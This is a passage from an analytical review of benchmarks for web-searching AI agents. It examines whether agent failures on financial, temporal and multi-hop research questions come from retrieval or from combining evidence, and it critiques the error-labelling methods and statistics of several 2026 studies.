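The correct method, which uses segment revenue, gives a result about 25% below the reference answer of 38,200 yuan and outside the accepted range. The wrong method uses a larger revenue figure and gives a result within 4% of the reference, which would be accepted. Xie and colleagues write that GPT-5.5's answer was 34% below the reference, but using a larger revenue figure can only raise the result. For segment revenue to give the reference answer, the margin would have to be about 27%, or BYD would have to have delivered only about 3.2 million vehicles. Either at least one of the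 published figures is wrong, or the reference answer comes from a different calculation.

The mistake is still a useful example of a composition failure, because the agent had the right revenue figure and used another one. It also shows that the labels overlap. Xie and colleagues call it an incomplete derivation, but applying a segment's margin to a whole company is equally an error of scope. If annotators had to choose between the two labels in many such cases, the 31% and 15% shares for the top four models depend partly on which label they preferred.

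### Is retrieval the bottleneck?

Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck, because missing sources explain only 12 to 14% of failures, while derivation and calibration problems explain more than 70%. They attribute the larger figure to incomplete derivation and hallucinated precision, but these two modes total only 53% for the top four models and 62% for the others. The total passes 70% only if it includes silent source choice.

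The scores by family weaken the conclusion further. Retrieval cells ask for a figure that a company has disclosed, and the models averaged only 33% on them, so at most about a third of these cells earned full credit and at least a third earned a quarter of a point or nothing. The average for derivation cells is less than seven points lower. Much of the loss therefore comes before any calculation.

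Some of this loss may have causes other than searching. For example, the retrieval column in the table on AI chips includes companies that don't disclose the figure, and an exact answer for those companies scores zero. A model can also find the right report but copy a figure for the wrong year. The low average shows that agents often failed to give a disclosed value, but it doesn't show why they failed.

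The models also rank much the same in every family. GPT-5.5 is first and Opus 4.7 second in all four, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K2.6 are always the last three. The rank correlation between any two families, calculated from the published scores, is at least 0.88. This suggests that finding and combining are not largely separate abilities, since some models would then probably be good at one and poor at the other, but nine models are too few to be sure. The columns also share sources, so an agent that misses a company's annual report may lose points in several families.

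The number of tool calls is another reason for doubt. The models averaged 25 to 42 calls per table, well below the limit of 200, although the reference answers for a table cite an average of 22 different web addresses. An agent that opened every needed page in so few calls would have little room for searches, dead ends or second sources. The agents may have run out of time or stopped looking too early.

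A failure counts as a "retrieval gap" only if the agent didn't find the source at all. If it finds the source but takes the wrong number from it, the failure gets another label. The 12 to 14% figure therefore supports only the narrower claim that agents usually reach some relevant source before they fail.

### What happens when agents receive the data

A more direct test is to give agents the data and see how much they improve. *FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,350 questions about financial indicators. For example, to find IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets between 2019 and 2021, an agent has to know the formula, find six figures, calculate three ratios and pick the smallest. The agents could search the web and run Python. The benchmark scores the formula, the collected data, the calculated indicators and the final answer separately.

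The best agent answered about 40% of the questions correctly. Most models gave the right formula more than 70% of the time, but accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points at the data stage. Yang and colleagues labelled the first error in 300 failed runs, 100 from each of three agents.

| First error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong data retrieved | 50.1% |
| Missing data | 19.8% |
| Wrong time window | 10.2% |
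| Wrong unit conversion | 7.6% |
| Wrong or incomplete formula | 8.6% |
| Numerical calculation | 2.7% |
| Wrong answer target | 1.0% |

The first four rows are data errors and add up to 87.7%. Calculation errors, which include early rounding, make up less than 3%. But the table counts only the first error, which inflates the share of errors from earlier stages. If an agent copied a wrong figure and later made an arithmetic mistake, the table would include only the copying error.

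The second test avoids this problem. When the agents received the formula and the raw data, their accuracy on company accounts and macroeconomic indicators generally rose above 80% and often approached 100%. The formulas may account for some of the improvement, but the agents already knew most of them. For these indicators, the main obstacle was getting correct data.

Results differed for technical indicators, which describe how a share price moves over time, for example through moving averages or volatility. Agents often need a long series of prices to calculate them. Even with the data supplied, accuracy was much lower on the medium and hard questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to rolling windows and other operations on sequences, where the agent has to select the right range of prices and process them in order. A code tool does the arithmetic, but the agent can still program the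 wrong window.

Much of the difference between the 87.7% in this study and the 12 to 14% in DeepWeb-Bench comes from how the two studies label errors. The closest match in *FinDeepIndicator* to a retrieval gap is missing data, at 19.8%. A wrong time window would probably count as scope drift in DeepWeb-Bench, and a unit error as incomplete derivation. Both studies are consistent with agents often finding a relevant source and then using the wrong figure from it.

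*FinRetrieval* (2026) shows how this can happen even when an agent understands the question. With access to a financial data tool, its best agent, Claude Opus with reasoning, answered 90.8% of questions correctly. Of the agent's 46 errors, 29 involved the wrong period and nine involved the wrong data series, such as gross instead of net production. The period errors arose mainly because the tool used date conventions that its documentation didn't explain. Documenting these conventions would probably help more than improving the model's search or arithmetic.

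## How is reasoning about dates and change over time tested?

Financial agents often use a real figure from the wrong period. Choosing the right period is one of several tasks that benchmarks call temporal reasoning. Others, such as subtracting dates or measuring growth, are mostly simple calculations once the agent has the right data.

### Five temporal demands

The four museums can illustrate five different demands.

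| Demand | Example question | Work with the data | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | How many years after the Alder did the Birch open? | Subtract | Two opening dates |
| Order | Did the Elm open before the Cedar? | Compare | Two opening dates |
| Change across a series | In which year between 2015 and 2025 did the Cedar's visitor numbers grow fastest? | Calculate yearly growth, find the largest | A comparable figure for every year |
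| State at a given date | Who was the Birch's director in June 1999? | None | A source that covers June 1999 |
| State now | Who is the Birch's director today? | None | A source that is still valid |

Opening dates don't change, so for the first two questions a page from 2005 is as useful as one from last week. The two questions about directors need no calculation, but the agent has to check which period a page describes. To measure change, the agent has to both check the period and calculate. If it uses the Cedar's 2019 figure for 2020, it gets the growth rates from 2019 to 2020 and from 2020 to 2021 wrong.

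An agent can't tell from a page's publication date alone which period the page describes. An annual report from March 2026 gives visitor numbers for 2025, and a page edited yesterday may still show the figure for 2019. An old page can also still be correct. If the Birch appointed its present director in 2011, the announcement from that year has the correct name, but the agent needs a newer source to confirm that she still has the job.

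### WebAggregatorQA's two temporal examples

The two temporal subtypes in WebAggregatorQA cover intervals and change. For intervals, Wang and colleagues ask which of Robert De Niro, Al Pacino, Christopher Walken and Jessica Lange had the longest interval between their first and most recent Oscar nominations without winning. One way to solve it has five steps:

1. List each actor's nominations.
2. Remove the nominations that won.
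3. Find the earliest and latest of the rest.
4. Subtract the years.
5. Find the actor with the longest interval.

Only the third and fourth steps involve dates. The others enumerate, filter and rank, so this is also a set operation.

Interpreting the question is harder than subtracting the dates. All four actors have won an Oscar, so "without winning" can't mean actors who never won. If it means nominations that didn't win, De Niro's nominations run from the 1977 ceremony (*Taxi Driver*) to the 2024 one (*Killers of the Flower Moon*), and Pacino's run from 1973 (*The Godfather*) to 2020 (*The Irishman*). Both intervals are 47 years, so the question has two answers. If all nominations count, De Niro leads with 49 years because his interval starts with his 1975 win for *The Godfather Part II*. An agent could get every date right and still be marked wrong for choosing a different reading.

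In the example question about change over time, the agent must find which country had the third-largest average annual percentage increase in nominal GDP between 1990 and 2022. For each country, it needs 33 yearly figures to calculate 32 growth rates, which it then averages to rank the countries. For 200 countries, it would need 6,600 GDP figures.

"Average" growth can also mean either the mean of the yearly rates or the compound rate, which is the constant yearly rate that leads from the first value to the last. Suppose one country's GDP goes from 100 to 200 and back to 100, while another's goes from 100 to 110 to 121. The first country's yearly rates are +100% and −50%, so its mean is 25% but its compound rate is zero. The second country grows by 10% on either measure, so the first ranks higher by the mean and lower by the compound rate. The agent must also decide how to treat countries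 such as Eritrea and South Sudan, which became independent after 1990. Leaving out one country near the top can change which one comes third.

A wrong answer to either question could come from a missing value, a misread condition or a different kind of average. A low score on "temporal" questions is therefore weak evidence that agents are bad at working with dates.

### Two failed runs

Two of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues published contained date errors, but neither error was in subtraction. One is the earlier example about university trustees, in which the agent recorded the year Mori Hosseini became chair as the year he joined, even though it had labelled the entry "member year". This is a composition failure, since the agent had opened the right page and retrieved text that included the correct year.

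In the other run, about the game *Lethal Company*, the agent had to calculate the monthly growth in average players from the month of one update to the month before the next major patch. It correctly identified the update as version 50, from April 2024. The next major patch was version 60, from August 2024, but the agent's search results mentioned speculation about a version 70. The agent assumed version 70 was the next patch and used player numbers up to March 2025.

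Compound monthly growth is (P₂/P₁)^(1/n) − 1, where P₁ and P₂ are the average numbers of players in the first and last months and n is the number of months between them. The correct period, April to July 2024, gives n = 3, while the agent's period gives n = 11. Suppose the game had 10,000 players in April, 7,290 in July and 5,000 the following March. The correct answer would be −10% a month, but the agent's period would give about −6%. The question also asked for a second game's growth over the same period, so the wrong end date would make both results wrong.

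Wang and colleagues classify the guess as faulty composition, followed by a failure to correct it. But the agent never finds the date of version 60 in the published steps, so the guess could equally be called a retrieval failure. Code would not have helped, because the formula still gives a result when the months are wrong.

### Why benchmarks fix the date

A question about the present needs a new gold answer whenever the facts change. Gupta and colleagues avoid this in DeepSearchQA by tying every question to a date or to a source that doesn't change. For example, one question asks in which years from 2020 to 2023 NVIDIA's share price grew by more than 125% while US GDP grew by more than 2.5%, and names the website to use for each figure. Wang and colleagues require answers that stay the same over time, and their construction prompt rules out real-time data.

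Fixed dates make it easier to compare agents tested in different months, but they also make the task easier. With "How many visitors did the Cedar receive in 2025?", the agent doesn't have to work out which year to look for. If the question is about the latest full year instead, the agent has to know today's date and check whether the museum has published newer figures. A benchmark with only fixed dates can't show whether an agent would notice that its figure is out of date.

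Checks that answers are stable can also miss relative time expressions. The question about the four actors refers to their "most recent" nominations, so a new nomination could change the answer. The trustee question covers a fixed period, 2014 to 2024, but asks about the "current" board, so the answer can change when a trustee leaves.

Another problem with fixed questions is that newer models may know the answers without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. With no tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore introduces 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before it was built.

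The 11 models tested scored at most 2% on these questions without search and between 28% and 43% with it. The paper reports that scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, but its table shows drops of 14 to 36 points. People solved 30% of BrowseComp and 31% of the new questions, which suggests that the new questions aren't much harder to research.

However, *LiveBrowseComp* excludes answers that may change within the 90 days, such as box-office totals and league standings. One question uses a software flaw disclosed in 2026 as a clue to an older flaw, and the answer is the year 2020. The agent has to find a recent fact but doesn't have to choose between an old value and a new one.

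*FinanceHarness* (2026) holds the available web constant instead of the question. Its agents search a collection of more than 100 million articles but can't open any published after an assigned cutoff date. With such a setup, researchers could ask for the latest figure and keep the same gold answer in later runs.

### Current and historical data in FinSearchComp

Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *FinSearchComp*, test current and historical questions separately. Their 635 questions about finance fall into three groups:

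- *Time-sensitive data fetching* asks for a current value, such as IBM's latest closing price.
- *Simple historical lookup* asks for a value at a fixed date, such as Starbucks's total assets on 27 September 2020.
- *Complex historical investigation* covers longer periods. One question asks in which month between January 2010 and April 2025 the S&P 500 share index rose most (April 2020, by 12.68%).

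These groups correspond to three of the five demands: what is true now, what was true on a given date, and what changed across a series. For current values, Hu and colleagues wrote code that fetches the correct answer from a data service. They ran the tests after the markets had closed and allowed a margin of error suited to each type of asset.

The table shows results for global markets from August 2025, for products that newer models have since overtaken. The experts also used search tools.

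| System | Current data | Historical lookup | Historical investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 73.3% | 51.4% |
| Grok 4 | 87.3% | 68.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 76.9% | 67.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 44.5% | 27.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 30.6% | 47.1% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.9% | 19.3% | 14.3% |

Hu and colleagues report that every model's score falls from current data to historical lookup to historical investigation, but their figures only partly support this. Historical investigation was hardest for all 12 web products in both the global and Greater China markets. However, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 did better on historical lookup than on current data in the global market, as did four products in Greater China, including Grok 4 and GPT-5-Thinking. Finding a current value, which is easy for an expert who knows where to look, was not always easy for an agent.

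Scores also depend heavily on the sources. Hu and colleagues used matching question templates for both markets, so the calculations should be similar, but Grok 4 scored 51.2% on historical investigation for global markets and 23.9% for Greater China. The experts did better on the Greater China questions (76.7%), so those questions don't seem harder. The gap is more likely to come from differences in language, training data and search tools than from a difference in date reasoning.

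Hu and colleagues also compared four models with and without search. Without search, the models scored zero on current data. Search raised their average score by 40.8 percentage points on current data, 29.0 on historical lookup and only 8.1 on historical investigation.

A comparison of two products built on DeepSeek R1 has a similar pattern. One of them, YuanBao, also had a plugin for financial data.

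| Product | Current data | Historical lookup | Historical investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own website | 37.3% | 35.2% | 14.0% |
| YuanBao, with financial plugin | 69.2% | 40.3% | 13.9% |

The plugin seems to have solved much of the problem of finding current values, although the two products may differ in other ways. It made no difference to historical investigation, possibly because the agent couldn't get long series from the plugin or couldn't process them. Hu and colleagues link the low scores on historical investigation partly to the lack of structured retrieval, such as database queries, in products that can only search. The question about the S&P 500 covers 184 months, so an agent without a downloadable table would have to collect many figures or find a page that already names the best month. Hu and colleagues also conclude from the YuanBao comparison that the model's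 own ability to search and reason with financial data matters.

### When the correct answer changes every day

In *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), every question asks for a current value. The wording stays the same, but each question's program fetches the gold answer from a professional data service every day. The questions are in Chinese and cover shares, funds, interest rates and economic data. Agents can only search the web and open pages.

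The gold answer changed at least once for 76 of 109 questions over three days in September 2026. An agent that copied the previous day's gold answers would have got 66 questions wrong on the second day and 68 on the third. Six recent models scored between 70.9% (Kimi K3) and 76.7% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), with Claude Opus 5 at 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 74.5%.

Each question in the pool used to study these changes needs only one value from the data service, so the benchmark mainly tests lookup. Agents typically failed by reporting a value with the wrong definition or from the wrong period, and rarely by searching too little. They typically ran several searches and compared two or three pages before answering.

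Some errors came from misreading the word "latest". If nobody trades a Hong Kong share on a given day, its latest trading session is an earlier day, but agents reported the empty day they saw on public pages. Weekends and time zones also affect which session is the latest. For Monday 14 September, the gold answers for US shares came from Friday 11 September, the last completed session. A bank deposit rate of 1.30% had an observation date of 15 January and was still correct in mid-September. The agent therefore has to work out which observation is still valid under the question's definition, rather than rely on the newest date on a page.

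Answers that change are not necessarily harder to find. *LiveSearch* also tested three agents on the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September. The gold answer changed between the two days for 56 questions and stayed the same for 29. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Agent | Changed answers (56): 14 Sept. | 16 Sept. | Same answers (29): 14 Sept. | 16 Sept. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | 42 | 21 | 15 |
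| Kimi K3 | 39 | 39 | 21 | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 38 | 41 | 21 | 16 |

On the first day, all three agents did slightly better on the questions whose answers stayed the same. Two days later, all three did clearly worse on these questions. Their gold answers were identical on both days, so a changed gold answer can't explain the drop. Each agent ran only once per day, so variation between runs or in the search results may account for much of it.

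### Separating date reasoning from lookup

Older tests of temporal reasoning, such as TimeQA (2021), TempReason (2023) and Test of Time (2025), mostly gave models the relevant text or facts and no search tools. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026) comes closest to separating date reasoning from lookup. Each of its puzzles gives several conditions and asks for every date that meets all of them, so the answer is a set intersection.

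For example, a puzzle might ask for all the Thursdays left in February after the 20th, in the year the Birch opened. The answer is 22 and 29 February 1968. The agent needs to know the opening year before it can start, and it will miss the second date if it doesn't account for 1968 being a leap year.

Wang and Dong generated 600 puzzles in two versions. One version refers to events and other facts, and the other replaces them with explicit dates, as if the museum puzzle said "1968". The table shows how often models from 2025, working without tools, found exactly the right dates.

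| Model | Facts to recall | Dates given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3% | 41.8% |

GPT-5 failed 15% of the puzzles even when given the dates, which suggests errors in applying the calendar or combining the conditions. Without the dates, its accuracy dropped another 29 points. Missing facts probably explain most of that drop but may not explain all of it, because some conditions refer to Chinese zodiac years or lunar months, which the model must also convert to dates when they aren't given.

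Web search improved results on the version with facts, but models still nearly always did best when given the dates, even though Wang and Dong had chosen events that are easy to find. Adding a code tool made GPT-5 less accurate on the version with facts, both with and without search. However, only GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 searched the live web, while the other models received text from the pages those two had cited. The puzzles test calendar conditions, not long intervals or yearly growth.

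*TEMPO* (2026) tests retrieval on its own. It has 1,730 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and checks whether the retrieved documents cover the periods a question needs. The best of 12 retrieval systems reached 71.4% on this measure. A system that finds figures for only one of two periods can't measure the change between them. Unlike these systems, agents browse repeatedly, so they might find the missing figures in a second search.

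No study seems to have tested web agents' date calculation separately from their retrieval on research questions like those in WebAggregatorQA. A study could do this by giving some agents the actors' full nomination records, or the complete table of GDP figures, and having others find the same data themselves. Each question would first need to have only one reading. Otherwise, a disagreement over what "without winning" means would count as an error in date reasoning.

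## Do agents fail at finding facts or at combining them?

Researchers can find out why agents fail in three ways. They can compare agents that are given the facts with agents that have to search for them, look only at runs in which the agent reached every gold reference, or read failed trajectories and label the error that caused each failure. These methods can produce very different figures for the same agent, which explains some of the disagreement between published studies.

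### One agent, three different figures

Suppose an agent attempts 100 questions. It finds all the evidence for 50 of them, and it has a 60% chance of combining evidence correctly on any question. It always fails if any of the evidence is missing.

| | Would combine the evidence correctly | Would combine it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Finds all the evidence | 30 (the correct answers) | 20 |
| Misses some evidence | 30 | 20 |

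The agent answers 30 of 100 questions correctly. Its score rises to 60% when researchers give it the evidence for every question, and it also scores 60% on the 50 runs in which it found all the evidence itself. If researchers label each failure by its earliest error, they attribute 50 of the 70 failures, or 71%, to retrieval. One team could therefore correctly report that the agent gets 40% of questions wrong even with perfect retrieval, and another that most failures start with retrieval. Perfect retrieval alone would fix only 30 of the 70 failures, because the agent would still combine the evidence wrongly in the other 40.

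Giving the agent the evidence is the only one of these methods that is an experiment. The model and the questions stay the same, so any rise in the score comes from what the agent received. In MExAS, for example, F1 rose above 90% when agents got a small set of documents instead of a large collection. But supplying the evidence also removes distracting pages, keeps the agent's history short and reveals part of the plan. An agent that receives the opening years of the Alder and the Birch, for instance, no longer has to work out that it needs them. The rise in the score can therefore overstate the benefit of better searching.

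Researchers can study complete runs using trajectories they already have. However, the agent's own searching determines which runs are complete, and it may find everything more often on easy questions. Suppose the invented agent combines evidence correctly for 80% of the 50 questions on which it finds everything and for 40% of the other 50. Its complete runs would be 80% correct, but it would score 60% if it were given the evidence for all 100 questions. An agent may also visit a page without seeing the relevant fact, or skip a gold reference and find the same fact elsewhere.

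Labelling the errors in each run gives the most detail about what agents do, but the result depends on which categories the annotators can choose from and which error they count when a run contains several. A label also involves a guess about what would have happened without the error, and researchers can check that guess only by correcting the error and letting the agent continue.

### WebAggregatorQA's complete runs

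Wang and colleagues argued that retrieval isn't enough, using runs in which the agent reached all the references. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 38 runs and answered 16 of these correctly (42.1%). Over all 159 questions, it answered 45 correctly (28.3%). If both figures come from the same set of runs, it was right in 29 of the other 121 (24%). The table applies the same calculation to GPT-4.1 and to WebAggregator-32B, a Qwen model trained on the benchmark's training data (taken here to be the Qwen3 version).

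| Model | Correct in complete runs | Correct in other runs | Failures in complete runs | Failures in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 of 38 (42%) | 29 of 121 (24%) | 22 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 31 of 129 (24%) | 20 | 98 |
| WebAggregator-32B | 10 of 28 (36%) | 32 of 131 (24%) | 18 | 99 |

All three models did better when they reached every reference, but the samples are small. For Claude, the difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 36. For GPT-4.1, the interval includes zero.

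The figures for a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, contain an error. Wang and colleagues report 9.7% accuracy over 22 complete runs, but two correct answers out of 22 would be 9.1% and three would be 13.6%. The number of runs may be wrong, since three out of 31 would give 9.7%. On any of these readings, the model was less accurate in its complete runs than its overall 14.5%, but by a few answers at most.

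In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe the 42.1% as Claude's score with the full reference context provided. In their results table, however, the figure covers runs in which the agent visited all the references and obtained the facts itself. The 38 questions are therefore a selected subset. They may be easier than average, for instance because they have fewer references or use pages that are easy to open. If so, Claude would score below 42.1% if given the references for all 159 questions. It could also score higher, since an agent given complete, well-ordered evidence may do better than one that collected it over 30 steps.

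In 22 runs, Claude reached every reference and still failed, which supports the claim that reaching the right pages doesn't guarantee a correct answer. These runs don't support the abstract's stronger conclusion that "compositional reasoning, not retrieval, is the true performance ceiling". Claude reached all the references on only 24% of the questions, and 92 of its 114 failures (81%) came in runs that missed at least one. A reader could use the same table to argue that retrieval is the main problem.

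Claude answered 29 questions correctly without reaching all the references, so a missing reference often didn't matter. Memory can explain only some of these answers, because Claude solved only about 11 questions without tools. If its accuracy in the 121 incomplete runs had risen from 24% to the 42% it achieved in the 38 complete runs, it would have gained about 22 correct answers and still failed 92 questions overall. This estimate is rough because it treats the complete runs as typical, but it suggests that neither better searching nor better combining alone would solve most of the benchmark.

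To find out what went wrong, Wang and colleagues examined 50 trajectories and described three groups of failures:

- *Information seeking*: the agent starts from poor queries, misses the gold references and settles for incomplete secondary sources.
- *Basic agent skills*: the agent makes invalid tool calls or exceeds the amount of text it can take in.
- *Compositional reasoning*: the agent misinterprets evidence or makes an unsupported assumption, lets small errors such as early rounding accumulate, or fails to correct an earlier mistake.

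The paper doesn't report how many trajectories fell into each group, and it notes that failures rarely occur in isolation. The sample doesn't match its description either. All 50 cases supposedly come from runs that retrieved every reference, but the information-seeking group consists of agents that failed to find them. And 28 of the cases come from WebAggregator-32B, which had 28 complete runs and answered 10 correctly, so at most 18 of them can have been failures. The groups are a useful list of what can go wrong, but they give little evidence of how common each problem is.

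### SearchAuditor: what counts as missing evidence?

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the labelling studies, covers 1,243 failed trajectories from eight open-weight models on five search benchmarks, including BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. All the models used the same harness, with one tool for searching and one for opening pages. For each failed run, annotators marked the earliest decision that led to the failure and assigned it one of six causes.

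| Cause | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Handles possible answers badly, for example by settling on one too soon | 27.2% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looks for the decisive evidence | 22.8% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepts a candidate that visibly violates a condition | 19.1% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusts a snippet or weak source without checking it | 16.5% |
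| Entity-relation misbinding | Attaches a correct fact to the wrong person, date or role | 11.3% |
| Unsupported answer | Guesses, with no more specific cause | 3.0% |

Liang and colleagues classify only 22.8% of failures as coverage gaps, but in many of the other 77.2%, the agent also never obtained the evidence it needed. The 22.8% figure therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that most failures are not retrieval failures. Suppose an agent is looking for the Norwegian museum that opened before 1950 and finds both the Alder and the Cedar in its search results. It chooses the Cedar because it is in Norway, and never opens the Alder's page. An annotator would label this failure "candidate mismanagement", although the agent never learned when the Alder opened.

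Liang and colleagues also checked whether the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved. It did in 25.0% of all failures, including 35.6% of those labelled candidate mismanagement and 12.4% of those labelled coverage gaps. This measure is also rough, because an answer can appear in different words, a calculated total may not appear on any page, and an agent can come across the right name without evidence that it is the right one. Still, the 25% is better evidence than the 77% of how often agents had the answer and failed to use it.

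Models that searched more had a smaller share of coverage gaps. The share was 29 to 33% for models that searched little and 16 to 19% for those that searched a lot. Across the eight models, its correlation with the median number of tool calls per failed run was −0.88. Liang and colleagues infer that beyond a certain amount of searching, an agent is limited by how well it manages candidates and conditions.

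Coverage gaps can become a smaller share of failures without agents getting worse at managing evidence. Suppose an agent has 100 failures, 30 of them from coverage gaps, and more searching fixes 15 of those. Coverage gaps now cause 15 of 85 failures, or 18%. The other causes still account for 70 failures, but their share has risen from 70% to 82%. The correlation also compares eight different models, so it can't show how one model would change if it searched more.

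The selection of trajectories probably makes missing evidence look rarer than it is. Annotators discarded 431 of the 1,674 failed runs with a gradable answer. They discarded some because the environment kept the decisive evidence from appearing, for example when every relevant page was unreachable, and others for unrelated reasons, such as an answer that was actually acceptable. If all 431 had been coverage gaps, such gaps would account for 43% of the failed runs, so the true share should lie between about 17% and 43%.

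Only one annotator labeled each trajectory, working from suggestions by Claude Opus 4.6, so the study doesn't show how often two people would choose the same cause. Other models had difficulty reproducing the labels, which matters for studies that rely on a language model to label errors. In the best automatic setup, GPT-5.5 chose the same cause as the annotator in 54.8% of cases and the exact step in 44.9%.

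Liang and colleagues also tested diagnoses by acting on them. Their auditing program picked the step where a run went wrong and wrote instructions for continuing from there. Kimi K2.6 resumed 213 failed runs on *LiveBrowseComp* with these instructions and corrected 37 of them. It corrected 20 when it started again and 12 when it resumed at the same step with only a general reminder to reconsider its approach. The specific instructions therefore helped, but 176 runs still failed, either because the diagnosis was wrong or because correcting one decision wasn't enough.

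### The same labels on different benchmarks

Comparisons within one study are easier to interpret because the labels mean the same thing throughout. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 300 questions from each of BrowseComp, GAIA and FRAMES. GPT-4.1 and human experts labelled every failed run by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. The stages were exploration, tool use, synthesis and running out of length. Exploration failures made up about 78% of failures on BrowseComp but about 6% on GAIA, where more failures occurred in synthesis. Exploration failures were also much rarer on FRAMES than on BrowseComp.

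In an exploration failure, the agent follows the wrong direction. That isn't quite the same as missing evidence, and Liang and colleagues might have labelled many such runs candidate mismanagement. This is one reason the 78% and the 22.8% don't contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues don't name the model used in the runs they labelled, so the percentages can't be tied to a particular agent.

Search queries vary more between runs on BrowseComp than on FRAMES and GAIA, which helps explain the difference between the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues ran each question five times and compared the queries using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. On BrowseComp, the average similarity fell from 0.53 in the first round of searching to 0.16 in the third, while on FRAMES and GAIA it was still above 0.54 in the third round. BrowseComp's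 clues evidently leave several directions open, and an agent that chooses badly may never return to the right one.

Exploring several directions improved the results. On a small version of BrowseComp, Qwen3.5-122B answered 46.7% of the questions correctly with a single run and 56.7% by a majority vote over five runs. It reached 60.0% with a method that proposes up to five starting points, explores each separately and then compares the evidence. Most of the improvement came from making more than one attempt.

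*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of stages on a version of BrowseComp-Plus with labelled page sections and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of multi-hop questions on Wikipedia. It counted a retrieval failure if no gold page appeared in the search results, a selection failure if one appeared but the agent didn't open it, and a synthesis failure if the agent opened one and still answered wrongly.

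Three runs on BrowseComp-Plus illustrate the different failures. In the first, no gold page ever appeared in the agent's results, and it answered "1845" when the correct answer was "Georgia Hirst". In the second, three of the four gold pages appeared, but the agent opened a list of the largest mosques instead and named the wrong mosque. In the third, the agent opened a section containing the correct answer, "Red", but replied "white".

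On BrowseComp-Plus, a conventional agent that opens whole pages had retrieval failures on 46.5% of all questions. The new system, Sieve, lets the agent search by title or section and open single sections, and it had retrieval failures on 42.7%. These failures accounted for about two thirds of the wrong answers with each system. On the Wikipedia collections, synthesis failures were the most common kind of failure, at 48 to 60% of all questions.

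These categories make synthesis failures look more common than they are. An agent that opens only one of the two pages it needs has missed evidence, but Wang, Chen and colleagues count this as a synthesis failure. Exact match raises the count further because it marks a correct answer as a failure if the agent phrases it differently. The Wikipedia result is therefore weaker evidence of poor reasoning than the percentages suggest. The BrowseComp-Plus result is more robust because these biases push against its finding.

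### Different agents, different errors

The kinds of errors agents make can depend as much on the model as on the benchmark. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini the same two tools, search and page fetching, and had GPT-5 label the errors. The table shows error counts for three of their four benchmarks, BrowseComp (100 tasks), xBench (100 tasks) and GAIA (103 tasks).

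| Error | BrowseComp: MiroThinker | GPT-5-mini | GAIA: MiroThinker | GPT-5-mini | xBench: MiroThinker | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 14 | 64 | 53 | 72 | 19 |
| Ignores retrieved evidence | 12 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| Relies on snippets | 17 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Stops too early | 4 | 20 | 12 | 41 | 1 | 75 |
| Follows irrelevant paths | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Searches with poor queries | 47 | 41 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

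On BrowseComp, poor queries were the most common error for both models, which fits the finding that exploration is the main difficulty there. On xBench, MiroThinker mostly failed by ignoring evidence it had already retrieved, while GPT-5-mini mostly failed by stopping before it had enough. Testing only one of these models could therefore give a misleading picture of whether agents in general fail at finding evidence or at using it.

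Several counts should be read with caution. MiroThinker's counts add up to 106 for the 100 BrowseComp tasks and to 96 for the Chinese version of that benchmark. On xBench, GPT-5-mini answered 41 questions correctly but had only 19 runs without an error, so at least 22 of its correct runs have an error label. The labels describe flaws in the process, not all of which caused a wrong answer.

The five categories also don't cover miscalculations or wrongly applied filters. Four describe how the agent searches, and the fifth covers evidence it overlooks. If an agent finds both visitor figures but adds them wrongly, the judge has to choose a category that doesn't fit. Yu and colleagues therefore can't show how often agents combine evidence wrongly.

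### Evidence that retrieval holds agents back

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can miss most of the sources when they have to collect a large set. It uses 72 highly cited survey articles on language models, each of which sorts its sources into a tree of categories. An agent receives only the survey's topic and has to find the papers and organize them. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the papers cited in the surveys, or about 11 out of 53 on average. Three newer agents, tested later, found at most 25.1%. The increase came mainly from listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

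Whether a survey should cite a paper is partly a matter of judgement, unlike whether a museum opened before 1950. Another expert would have cited a somewhat different set, so low recall here doesn't mean that agents missed four out of five essential papers, and some of their extra papers may be reasonable choices. In 119 of 504 runs, the agent listed the original survey among its results. That survey's reference list contains the papers the agent was supposed to find, so an agent that opened the survey and used the list could have avoided most of the searching.

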